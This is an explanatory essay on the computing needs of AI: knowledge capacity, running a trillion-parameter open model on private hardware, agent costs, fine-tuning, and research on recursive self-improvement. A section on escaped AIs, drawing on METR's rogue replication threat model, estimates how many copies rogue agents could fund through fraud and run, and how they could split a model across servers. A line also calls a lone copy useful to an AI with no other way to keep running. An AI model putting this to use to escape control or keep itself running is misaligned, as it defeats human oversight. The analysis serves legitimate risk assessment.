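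| Model | Parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each | Capacity at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *microgpt* | 4,192 | 1 KB | 1.9 KB |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | 31 MB | 56 MB |
| Phone-sized model | 8 billion | 2 GB | 3.6 GB |
| Very large model | 1 trillion | 250 GB | 450 GB |

Even at the higher figure, *microgpt* has less than half a bit of capacity for each of the 32,000 names in its training data. It cannot memorise the list, so it learns which letters tend to follow which. A larger model can keep these general patterns and also store rarer facts. Each rare fact helps predict only a few tokens, which probably explains part of why loss falls slowly as models grow.

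The limits are not very severe for ordinary reference knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Turing's billion bits would need 500 million parameters. In their experiments, rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits after training reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the same 14 billion bits would take 20 billion parameters, so using fewer bits per weight would make the file larger, at 10 gigabytes instead of 7.

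These measurements concern facts stored in the weights. A machine can also keep facts as ordinary text on its disk and search for them, though searching takes time and the retrieved text takes up space in the model's input. Neither experiment measured how many parameters a model needs to reason well about what it finds.

### Content against architecture

In 2008 Hanson argued that a capable AI would need a great deal of content, meaning accumulated knowledge of particular subjects. His chapter "I Heart Cyc", in the volume of his debate with Yudkowsky, is about the project that Lenat began after Eurisko. Cyc's staff spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand in a formal language. Yudkowsky expected a good architecture to acquire most of its content itself. He pointed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which he thought came from humans' better design. Hanson saw that difference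 as a one-time gain, because it let people accumulate knowledge through culture.

This dispute matters for hardware. If ability comes mostly from architecture, someone might discover a good one and run it on whatever machine is at hand. If it comes mostly from content, a system needs computing resources to obtain, process and store that content.

The blogger 1a3orn compared the two men's predictions with later events in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?* (2023). He judged Yudkowsky's prediction about Cyc to be the better one, since Cyc never led to general intelligence. He favoured Hanson on content, because the most capable systems had learned from vast amounts of human writing.

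That verdict is fairer about the amount of content than about its form. Hanson expected many companies to contribute separate modules and specialised knowledge. Language models instead use one short learning program to train a single network on material from every field, and that network can translate, write code and answer legal questions. Yudkowsky was right that nobody would have to enter the knowledge by hand. But he has since written that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity generalising systems needed, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. He added that systems might reach or pass human level in interesting ways before any recursive self-improvement began.

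AlphaGo Zero still needed content, which it generated by using computation to play millions of games against itself. Its success therefore doesn't settle the question in favor of architecture either. The same approach can work wherever a program can check its own results with little computation, as with formal proofs or code that has to pass tests. It is much harder to use for questions that only an experiment or a historical record can answer.

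Some researchers accept all this and still expect a compact AI. They argue that large models demonstrate one route to intelligence but give little evidence about whether it is the most efficient, and that the human brain suggests a far more efficient learning algorithm exists. Others reply that several alternatives to the transformer, with quite different designs, have roughly matched it without clearly surpassing it. If very different designs perform similarly, ability may come mostly from scale. But these alternatives also learn mainly by predicting text, so their shared limits could come from that method rather than from a general law of learning.

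The history of the transformer gives some support to the first group. OpenAI estimates that a training run in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An RTX 5090 could perform that many operations in about ten hours at its 16-bit peak. A small machine could therefore handle one successful training run of a design that changed the field. The estimate leaves out the failed experiments, and researchers needed much larger runs to show how far the design could go. Someone with a gaming PC might similarly find a better architecture but be unable to train anything powerful with it.

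### Tiny networks for narrow puzzles

*Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) describes a model that achieves high performance with only 7 million parameters in two layers. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 14 megabytes, less than a single photograph from some cameras.

The network holds a puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the process. One puzzle can pass through the same two layers hundreds of times. Repeating the computation lets the model store fewer parameters, which suits a machine with little memory.

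The model solved about 85% of a set of hard mazes. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Several language models of the time, with thousands of times more parameters, scored lower. The model scored about 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A variant with 5 million parameters solved 87% of a set of very difficult sudokus.

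These results weaken the claim that multi-step reasoning always needs a huge network. They also show that Kaplan's power laws hold only when there is enough data. The sudoku and maze networks each learned from about a thousand puzzles, plus altered copies. Adding layers made the results worse because the larger networks overfitted.

But each network handles only the kind of puzzle it trained on. The variant with the best sudoku score solved none of the mazes. For the ARC tests, training included the example grids from the test puzzles and a learned label for each puzzle, so the network needs further training before it can attempt a new one. People also chose the format, collected the puzzles and supplied the correct answers.

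The network can also store very little knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, its 7 million parameters hold 1.75 megabytes. It cannot read instructions or write a program, and it gives one fixed answer to each input, whereas a language model can produce many continuations. An AI researcher would need to understand documentation, choose a problem and notice when an experiment had gone wrong, and none of these tasks comes as a grid with a known solution. Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments do not settle whether reusing a few layers in this way could make a general model much smaller.

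## What it takes to run a frontier model on hardware of one's own

A model that can write software, read documents and operate a computer needs far more weights than Jolicoeur-Martineau's puzzle solvers. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a good example because its size is public. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run them. Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

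Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are active for each token. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its weights belong to separate groups, called experts, and a small part of the network selects which ones to use. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that four of the 128 experts are used at each step, plus one that is always used. The selection changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all the weights available even though it uses only about 5% of them at a time.

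Some open models are stronger than Large 4. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview version scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while at least five Chinese open models scored between 39 and 46. One of those, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the models' sizes, and these models may need much more hardware.

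### Fitting the weights into memory

At 8 bits per weight, 1.05 trillion weights take up 1.05 terabytes, and at 4 bits they take up 525 gigabytes. Actual files are somewhat larger because such formats store a scaling factor with each small group of weights and usually keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on private machines, lists 1,115 gigabytes for the 8-bit version and 605 gigabytes, or about 4.6 bits per weight, for the 4-bit version. Unsloth recommends 630 gigabytes of memory for the 4-bit version to leave room for intermediate results.

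| Processor | Memory each | Number needed for 630 GB | Price of the cards, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 20 | $100,000–190,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 7 | $98,000–112,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 3 | Sold mainly in complete servers |

Even the bare 525 gigabytes would need 17 gaming cards. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs to run its own 4-bit version. The examples in Mistral's documentation all use eight. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, so running one copy on four GPUs takes roughly a thousandth as many chips as training did.

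Unsloth also offers much smaller files, a "2-bit" version of 378 gigabytes and a "1-bit" version of 233 gigabytes. The "1-bit" version actually uses about 1.8 bits per weight. Unsloth measured how often each compressed model ranks the same next token first as the original does. The 4-bit version agreed 97.8% of the time, the 2-bit version 95.6% and the 1-bit version 90.6%. The 1-bit version therefore has a different first choice about once every 11 tokens, compared with once every 45 for the 4-bit version. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a synonym, but an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens has many chances to go wrong. Unsloth tested its own files, and its figures measure agreement on single tokens, not how many tasks the compressed model can finish.

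Even the smallest file is seven times too big for an RTX 5090.

### Memory speed limits a single conversation

Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 1.04 × 10¹¹ FLOP for Large 4. The machine also has to read those 52 billion weights, which come to 26 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Suppose that a machine can hold the whole model, reads its memory at 1 terabyte per second and performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

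- Reading the weights takes 26 GB ÷ 1 TB/s = 26 milliseconds, which allows 38 tokens a second.
- The arithmetic takes 1.04 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 1.04 milliseconds, which would allow 960 tokens a second.

The arithmetic circuits would be idle about 96% of the time. The actual file uses 4.6 bits per weight, so reading it takes longer and the limit falls to 33 tokens a second.

The imbalance is even larger on current GPUs. At 4-bit precision, each byte requires only four operations, but the RTX 5090 can perform more than 900 in the time it takes to read one byte, and a Blackwell Ultra GPU nearly 1,900.

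When a machine reads a prompt, it has all of the tokens at the start and can process many of them with one pass over the weights, so how fast it reads depends on how fast it does arithmetic rather than on memory bandwidth. 9to5Mac's *Apple shows how much faster the M5 runs local LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which Apple gave several models prompts of 4,096 tokens on laptops with its M4 and M5 chips and measured how fast they wrote the next 128. The M5, which has 28% more memory bandwidth, wrote 19–27% faster. The time to the first token depended instead on arithmetic speed.

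A gaming PC could in principle leave most of Large 4 on its disk and fetch the experts it needs for each token. A disk that delivers 10 gigabytes per second would take 2.6 seconds to supply the 26 gigabytes needed for each token, so the PC would write about 1,400 tokens an hour. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would speed this up somewhat. Splitting a model between a graphics card and main memory is faster than using the disk, but Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis* warns that speed still drops sharply, because the connection between the two is much slower than the card's own memory. A typical gaming PC also has only 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory, which would hold a small part of Large 4.

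Servers without GPUs do better. A server with twelve memory channels of 48 gigabytes per second each has a total bandwidth of about 0.58 terabytes per second and can hold 768 gigabytes of memory or more. The 4-bit file fits in that memory, and the bandwidth sets a theoretical limit of 19 tokens a second. Such a server would read long prompts slowly, because ordinary processors do far less arithmetic per second than GPUs.

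### Long contexts need more memory

A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, including everything it has written so far. The machine stores intermediate results for this text in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the text, and the machine has to read both the cache and the weights for every token it writes.

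A user's measurements in oMLX's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506* show how much this matters. The user ran a much smaller Mistral model, with 24 billion parameters, on an Apple M3 Ultra with 256 gigabytes of memory:

| Context (tokens) | Peak memory | Writing speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.1 GB | 47.4 |
| 16,000 | 15.7 GB | 30.3 |
| 64,000 | 23.3 GB | 14.8 |
| 128,000 | 33.8 GB | 8.1 |
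| 195,000 | 44.7 GB | 5.4 |

Each additional token of context took up about 160 kilobytes. A model that occupies 13 gigabytes in a short conversation therefore outgrows a 32-gigabyte card before its context reaches 128,000 tokens. The machine also needed 11 minutes to read the 128,000 tokens before it wrote anything.

The extra memory explains only part of the slowdown. Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026) gives the M3 Ultra's bandwidth as 819 gigabytes per second, enough to read 33.8 gigabytes about 24 times a second, which is three times the measured speed. Comparing each new token with all the earlier ones also takes arithmetic, and the software may handle this part less efficiently.

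Large 4 accepts contexts of up to 1,048,576 tokens. If its cache also used 160 kilobytes per token, a full context would add about 170 gigabytes. The real figure may be lower, since some newer designs compress the cache.

### Speeds on a single workstation

Apple's most expensive desktop computers suit large models unusually well because their processors and graphics circuits share one large memory. Large 4 runs at about 15 tokens a second on a single Mac with the M3 Ultra chip and 512 gigabytes of memory, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), which credits the test to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The 4-bit file would not fit, so the testers must have used a more compressed one. Memory bandwidth would have limited the speed to about 55 tokens a second with the smallest 2-bit file, or about 34 with the larger 3-bit file. The measured speed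 was therefore between a quarter and a half of the limit.

Older tests on the same type of machine show that the number of active weights affects speed more than the total number does. In *M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3*, the blogger SomeOddCodeGuy ran a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active. The main test in the same blogger's *Running Llama 3.1 405b q6 and Command-A 111b Q8 on M3 Ultra* was of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

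| Model | Active weights | Context (tokens) | Reading speed (tokens per second) | Writing speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, 4-bit | 37 billion | 4,700 | 64 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V3, 4-bit | 37 billion | 12,700 | 59 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 6-bit | 405 billion | 12,400 | 23 | 1.25 |

DeepSeek V3 is larger than Llama but generated text more than five times as fast at a similar context length. Llama took 13 minutes to process the prompt and generate a 319-token answer. Hardware Corner's *Llama 4 Scout & Maverick Benchmarks on Mac* found a similar speed for DeepSeek V3 with different software, 5.8 tokens a second at a context of nearly 16,000 tokens.

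Speculative decoding uses some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small model quickly predicts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass over its weights, keeping those before the first one it rejects. SomeOddCodeGuy ran Llama 405B at about 1.5 tokens a second instead of 1.25 by using a 3-billion-parameter model for the predictions. The method tends to help mixture-of-experts models less, because checking several tokens together usually means reading more experts.

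The newer M5 Ultra chip reads memory at 1.2 terabytes per second and also comes with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. If generation speed rises in proportion to bandwidth, as it nearly did in Apple's laptop test, Large 4 should generate about 22 tokens a second on it. That is fast enough to be useful for one agent, but the machine has sixteen times the memory of the best gaming card, and the weights must still be compressed below 4 bits.

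### Why a shared server is cheaper than a lone copy

Serving many conversations with one pass over the weights reduces weight-reading most in a dense model, where a hundred conversations need almost the same amount as one. In a mixture-of-experts model, the saving grows more slowly as conversations are added, because different conversations use different experts.

Suppose that every token picks 4 of Large 4's 128 experts at random. The chance that a batch of B tokens leaves a particular expert unused is (31/32)ᴮ, about 78% for eight tokens and under 2% for 128. The published totals imply that about 20 billion weights work for every token and 1,030 billion belong to the experts that the model chooses among. At 4 bits per weight, the reading then comes to:

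| Conversations advancing together | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 GB | 26 GB |
| 8 | 125 GB | 16 GB |
| 32 | 338 GB | 11 GB |
| 128 | 516 GB | 4 GB |
| 1,024 | 525 GB | 0.5 GB |

With a thousand conversations running at once, each token requires a fiftieth as much reading of weights as it does for a lone copy. Each conversation has its own cache, so this saving doesn't apply to the caches, which eventually limit how many conversations fit on a server.

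Home machines gain much less from handling several requests at once. On the M3 Ultra with the 24-billion-parameter model, two simultaneous requests raised the total speed from 47 to 71 tokens a second. In another oMLX test, with older software and a larger file, four requests raised it only from 34 to 47, so each ran at about a third of the speed of a single request.

The difference shows in prices. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million output tokens. A Mac that writes 15 tokens a second produces 54,000 in an hour, which Mistral would sell for about 11 cents. Xataka's test machine, a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra and 256 gigabytes of memory, costs €16,329, or about €0.62 an hour over three years of nonstop use. To match Mistral's price for output, even with free electricity, it would have to write more than 80 tokens a second. It can hold only the smallest version of Large 4. Its bandwidth limits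 that version to about 104 tokens a second, and the M3 Ultra fell far short of such limits in the tests.

A lone copy can still be worth having if its owner wants privacy or is an AI with no other way to keep running. But the price of a commercial service is a poor guide to the cost of running a model on one's own hardware.

### Splitting a model across home computers

Twenty gaming PCs, each with an RTX 5090, together have enough memory for the 4-bit version of Large 4. The simplest way to combine them is a pipeline, in which each PC holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its result to the next PC for every token. Since each PC has to wait for the one before it, adding PCs makes room for more weights but does not speed up a single conversation.

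The result that passes between PCs is small. For a model whose layers exchange 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each, it takes up about 32 kilobytes. Suppose that each home connection has a delay of 25 milliseconds and uploads 20 megabits, or 2.5 megabytes, per second. The time per token is then

reading the weights + number of links × (delay + message size ÷ upload speed)

which comes to 14 + 20 × (25 + 13), or about 774 milliseconds. The twenty PCs would write 1.3 tokens a second. With the same cards in one room on a fast local network, the links would add less than 2 milliseconds in total, and the theoretical limit would be over 60 tokens a second.

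Petals, a system that Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues described in 2022, divides a model among volunteers' GPUs over the Internet. It ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token a second on consumer GPUs. This was faster than running the model on one GPU and repeatedly loading the weights from elsewhere in the computer, but too slow for an agent that has to write tens of thousands of tokens.

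Splitting every layer among all the PCs would let them read their weights at the same time, but they would have to exchange results within each layer. With 60 layers and two exchanges in each, the 25-millisecond delays alone would add three seconds per token. Speculative decoding helps more, because the PCs can check several guessed tokens in a single trip through the pipeline.

A pipeline can also process many conversations at once, with each PC working on a different one. The upload speed in the example would allow about 76 tokens a second in total, though each conversation would still get 1.3 tokens a second or less. Memory is the next limit. Twenty cards have 640 gigabytes and the weights take up 605, which leaves room for about 220,000 tokens of context across all conversations if each token needs 160 kilobytes.

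Pooled home computers are therefore better suited to many slow tasks than to one urgent task. They might be fast enough for a research project made of thousands of independent searches, but a single long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the last, would take days.

### What long agent tasks cost

An agent is a model that works in a loop. An ordinary program, called a scaffold, gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes and adds the results to its context, so the model has more text to process at each step.

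Take a task of 100 steps, in each of which the model reads 1,500 new tokens and writes 500. By the end, it has read 150,000 new tokens and written 50,000. Without a cache, however, the machine would have to process the earlier text again at each step, nearly 10 million tokens in all. Mistral charges $0.70 for a million ordinary input tokens but only $0.07 for a million that are already in its cache, which gives:

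| Part of the task | Tokens | Cost with a cache | Cost without a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text, used again | 9.9 million | $0.69 | $6.93 |
| New text to read | 150,000 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Text the model writes | 50,000 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Total | 10.1 million | about $0.90 | about $7.14 |

If the task would take a person an hour, the model does an hour's work for about 90 cents. If it succeeds only half the time, the expected cost of a success is $1.80, assuming the user can recognise a failure and each attempt has an independent chance of success. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so this estimate is often too low.

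The same task would probably take several hours on a private workstation. Writing takes 56 minutes at 15 tokens a second, and reading takes another 39 minutes at the 64 tokens a second that DeepSeek V3 reached on the M3 Ultra, but both speeds fall as the context grows towards 200,000 tokens.

A model's number of active parameters is a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task. Tom's Hardware, citing Artificial Analysis, reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 42 billion active parameters, cost $0.13 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 40 billion, cost $2.01 and scored one point lower. Companies set different prices, and models differ in how much they write before they answer. Mistral says that Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on a set of programming tests where the two score within a point of each other. On one's own hardware, a reduction like that nearly halves the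 time spent generating text.

Harder tasks appear to need more inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results from the research group Epoch AI with the prices of dozens of models between April 2024 and October 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell steeply, but the cost of running the tests on new models stayed flat or rose because developers made their models larger and had them reason at greater length. A full run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, cost thousands of dollars with some models.

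Gundlach and colleagues also draw on earlier findings that test scores rise with the logarithm of the computation used for inference, at least until they approach the maximum, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the computation needed. If a harder version of the 100-step task needed ten times as much writing, the workstation would take more than nine hours to produce the output alone, even at its short-context speed. Commercial services can shorten the wait by running several attempts in parallel on different processors, but a machine that holds one copy of the model has to run most of them one after another.

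### How many copies could escaped AIs run?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, considered what would happen if AI agents escaped human control, earned money and bought hardware to run more copies. It found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. It calculated, for example, that agents with 5% of the market in fraudulent business emails would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

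The hardware of 2026 makes the lower part of that range plausible for a model like Large 4. A server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs has 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves 1.7 terabytes after loading the 4-bit weights. If each copy keeps a context of 100,000 tokens, its cache takes 16 gigabytes at 160 kilobytes per token, so the server has room for about 100 copies. Reading the weights and all the caches takes 36 milliseconds at 64 terabytes per second, so each copy can generate up to 28 tokens a second. At half a million dollars per server, $300 million would buy 600 servers, enough to run about 60,000 copies, excluding the cost of electricity and buildings. The amount of human work these copies could do depends on how many tasks the model can complete without help.

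Older servers leave much less room. A common type has eight H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total. Mistral's previous large model, with 675 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, takes up about 340 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits easily. Large 4 needs 630 gigabytes, so almost nothing remains for its caches. At 3 bits, the file shrinks to 493 gigabytes, which leaves room for the caches of about nine copies, each with a context of 100,000 tokens.

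Critics of the idea of large rogue populations point out that the best models may not fit on an eight-GPU server. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take 5 terabytes at 4 bits, or almost all the memory of eight H100 servers. Three Blackwell Ultra servers could hold it with some room to spare.

Size alone wouldn't prevent an escaped AI from running such a model, because it could split the model's layers across servers in a pipeline. If each token required 32 kilobytes of traffic between servers, a connection of 1 gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Data centres offer such connections, though a model that sent more data or used its weights more sparsely could reach the limit sooner. The first copy of the larger model would need several servers instead of one, and if any of them went offline, the model would stop until another machine had loaded the missing layers.

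## What it takes for a model to improve itself

Early writers expected a seed AI to grow by rewriting its own code. A language model on its own server can also edit code, including the program that runs it, but that program contains almost none of the model's ability. It only combines the input with the weights in a fixed series of calculations. A better version would produce the same text faster or with less memory, and even that gain is limited. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if such a program already runs at 50% efficiency, no rewrite can more than double its speed.

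A model's abilities are in its weights, which it can't rewrite the way a programmer rewrites code. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights, none of them labeled. Training is the only known way to find values that make a model more capable in general.

That leaves three ways for an AI to improve itself. It can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools. It can fine-tune its weights, which means training them further on a fairly small amount of new data. Or it can train a successor from random weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys AI systems that adapt their own scaffolds, train on data they generate and carry out AI research.

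### Fine-tuning and full training

Rewriting a scaffold takes only inference. The other two options require training, and the computation for that is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this rule to INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, and gets 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest internet training runs at that time took up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch estimates that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, took about a thousand times more. A reasonable estimate for a frontier training run in 2025 is therefore 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A gaming card that sustains 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 40% of the RTX 5090's 16-bit peak, would take about 190,000 years to complete such a run.

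Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion more to make a chat assistant. The table also shows times for a server with eight H100 GPUs, again at 40% of peak speed.

| Task | Computation (FLOP) | One gaming card | Eight H100 GPUs |
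|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Covenant-72B | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 2.4 years | 23 days |
| Training Covenant-72B from scratch | 4.8 × 10²³ | 180 years | 4.7 years |
| Frontier run of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 years | 5,000 years |

These times don't account for memory. Covenant-72B's weights alone take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits, far more than a gaming card holds, and ordinary training needs several times that. A common shortcut keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This avoids most of the extra memory but only about a third of the arithmetic, because the calculation still runs through the whole model in both directions. An AI the size of Large 4 would have little choice but to use this shortcut on a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, because its weights at 16 bits fill 2.1 of the server's 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory.

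Fine-tuning can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A model can learn from its own work this way wherever a program can check the answers, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Epoch AI notes that writing the attempts takes more GPU time than adjusting the weights, because memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

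### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a complicated system. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no feasible version could be built until agents based on language models became available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

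The system starts with a single coding agent whose scaffold has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks an earlier agent, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. A separate model reads the records of a task the agent failed and suggests one improvement. The agent then writes that improvement into its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. About half of the new versions could still edit code, and these went into an archive from which any later round could start.

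The underlying models stayed the same throughout. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Sensible engineering changes let the agent view a file by line numbers, replace single passages, and have a model pick the best of several attempts at a task.

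About 19 of the 30 percentage points gained came without recursion. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, so improvements never helped to produce further improvements, and it reached 39% on SWE-bench. A version that kept only the latest agent, with no archive, reached just 23%.

There are two reasons for some caution about the scores. The system chose its best agents by their results on a subset of tasks, which favours agents that did well by luck. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, more than 7 points above its score on the full set. The model that suggested improvements also saw the official tests for the tasks that agents had failed, although the researchers looked for hard-coded answers and found none.

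The version without recursion improved early and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues report no such plateau for the full system and leave open whether a longer run would have raised its score further, though they expect the fixed model to limit it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent's score rose to 59.5%, while the original scaffold with that model scored only 19%. On Polyglot, where the system had tested its agents with a small model, o3-mini, the best scaffold added only about one point when used with stronger models. Much of that scaffold's benefit probably came from making up for o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

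One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly because each new version has to attempt many tasks. Testing one version on 60 tasks cost about $350. The single workstation from the previous section takes several hours to complete a long agent task. At three hours per task, 80 rounds would take about a year, assuming half of the versions failed and were dropped after the first ten tasks.

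Some other systems can rewrite more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could not alter its own procedure for choosing parents and keeping an archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools while it works on a task, so it doesn't need a long series of test rounds first.

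### Does AI research need a large computer?

To get a much better model than its current one, an AI has to train a successor, and on modest hardware it would need far better training methods. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a research organisation of AI agents, people and automated tests, as well as through an AI editing itself. Researchers disagree about how much computation the search for better methods needs.

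*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the computation used in the original experiments for 36 innovations used to train the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, including the runs that tested variations of the design. The gaming card above could do the same computation in under six days. About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, and about half with no more computation than training GPT-2 took.

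Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they make a calculation more efficient without changing its result. Some of those still need a large machine. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many processors, was tested on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

These results suggest that an AI with one server could make real discoveries. Eight H100s can complete an experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP in about nine hours. Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that tried about 700 ways to speed up the training of a GPT-2-level model. The 20 it kept cut training time by 11% and also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

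But Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments that never reached the published papers, and much of the later work that showed a method still helped at larger scale. The computation used to develop new methods, excluding those that needed almost none, is also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, or ten years of work for the same server. This figure is an estimate of how much computation researchers are likely to use, which may be well above what they need, because researchers with less hardware would run smaller experiments.

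Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more thinking can replace experiments. They model research output as a combination of labour and computation, with a number σ for how easily one replaces the other. Above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computation. Below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole effort. Suppose that the two start out equally important and that the number of equally good researchers grows a thousandfold while computation stays fixed:

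| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computation as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. But the models also became larger, so each experiment near the frontier required more computation. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computation, their estimate of σ was about zero.

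If σ is 2.58, an AI with one server could make up for running few experiments by thinking harder about them. If σ is near zero, it would be stuck, because even an experiment a thousandth the size of a 2025 frontier run would take it five years.

The data don't settle the matter. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they assumed that research computation was always a third of training computation. A constant error in that ratio would not affect their estimate of σ, but the estimate could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the years.

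Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI progress might accelerate, has argued that computation need not be a bottleneck. On this view, many capable AI researchers would choose better experiments, design them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Past data can't rule this out, because no company has ever had so much research labour relative to its computation. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at full scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computation mixed and concludes that the outcome depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, which nobody has established.

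Davidson's argument applies more strongly to a company with a data centre than to an AI on a single server. The company can run thousands of AI researchers and still have computation left for experiments. On one server, any time used for experiments reduces the time the AI has for thinking.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the whole feedback loop is, without choosing a value for σ. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Raising the index by one point requires training methods that are about 15% more efficient. They also estimate that research effort and efficiency have each tripled every year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. For progress to accelerate without more staff or computation, each extra point therefore has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

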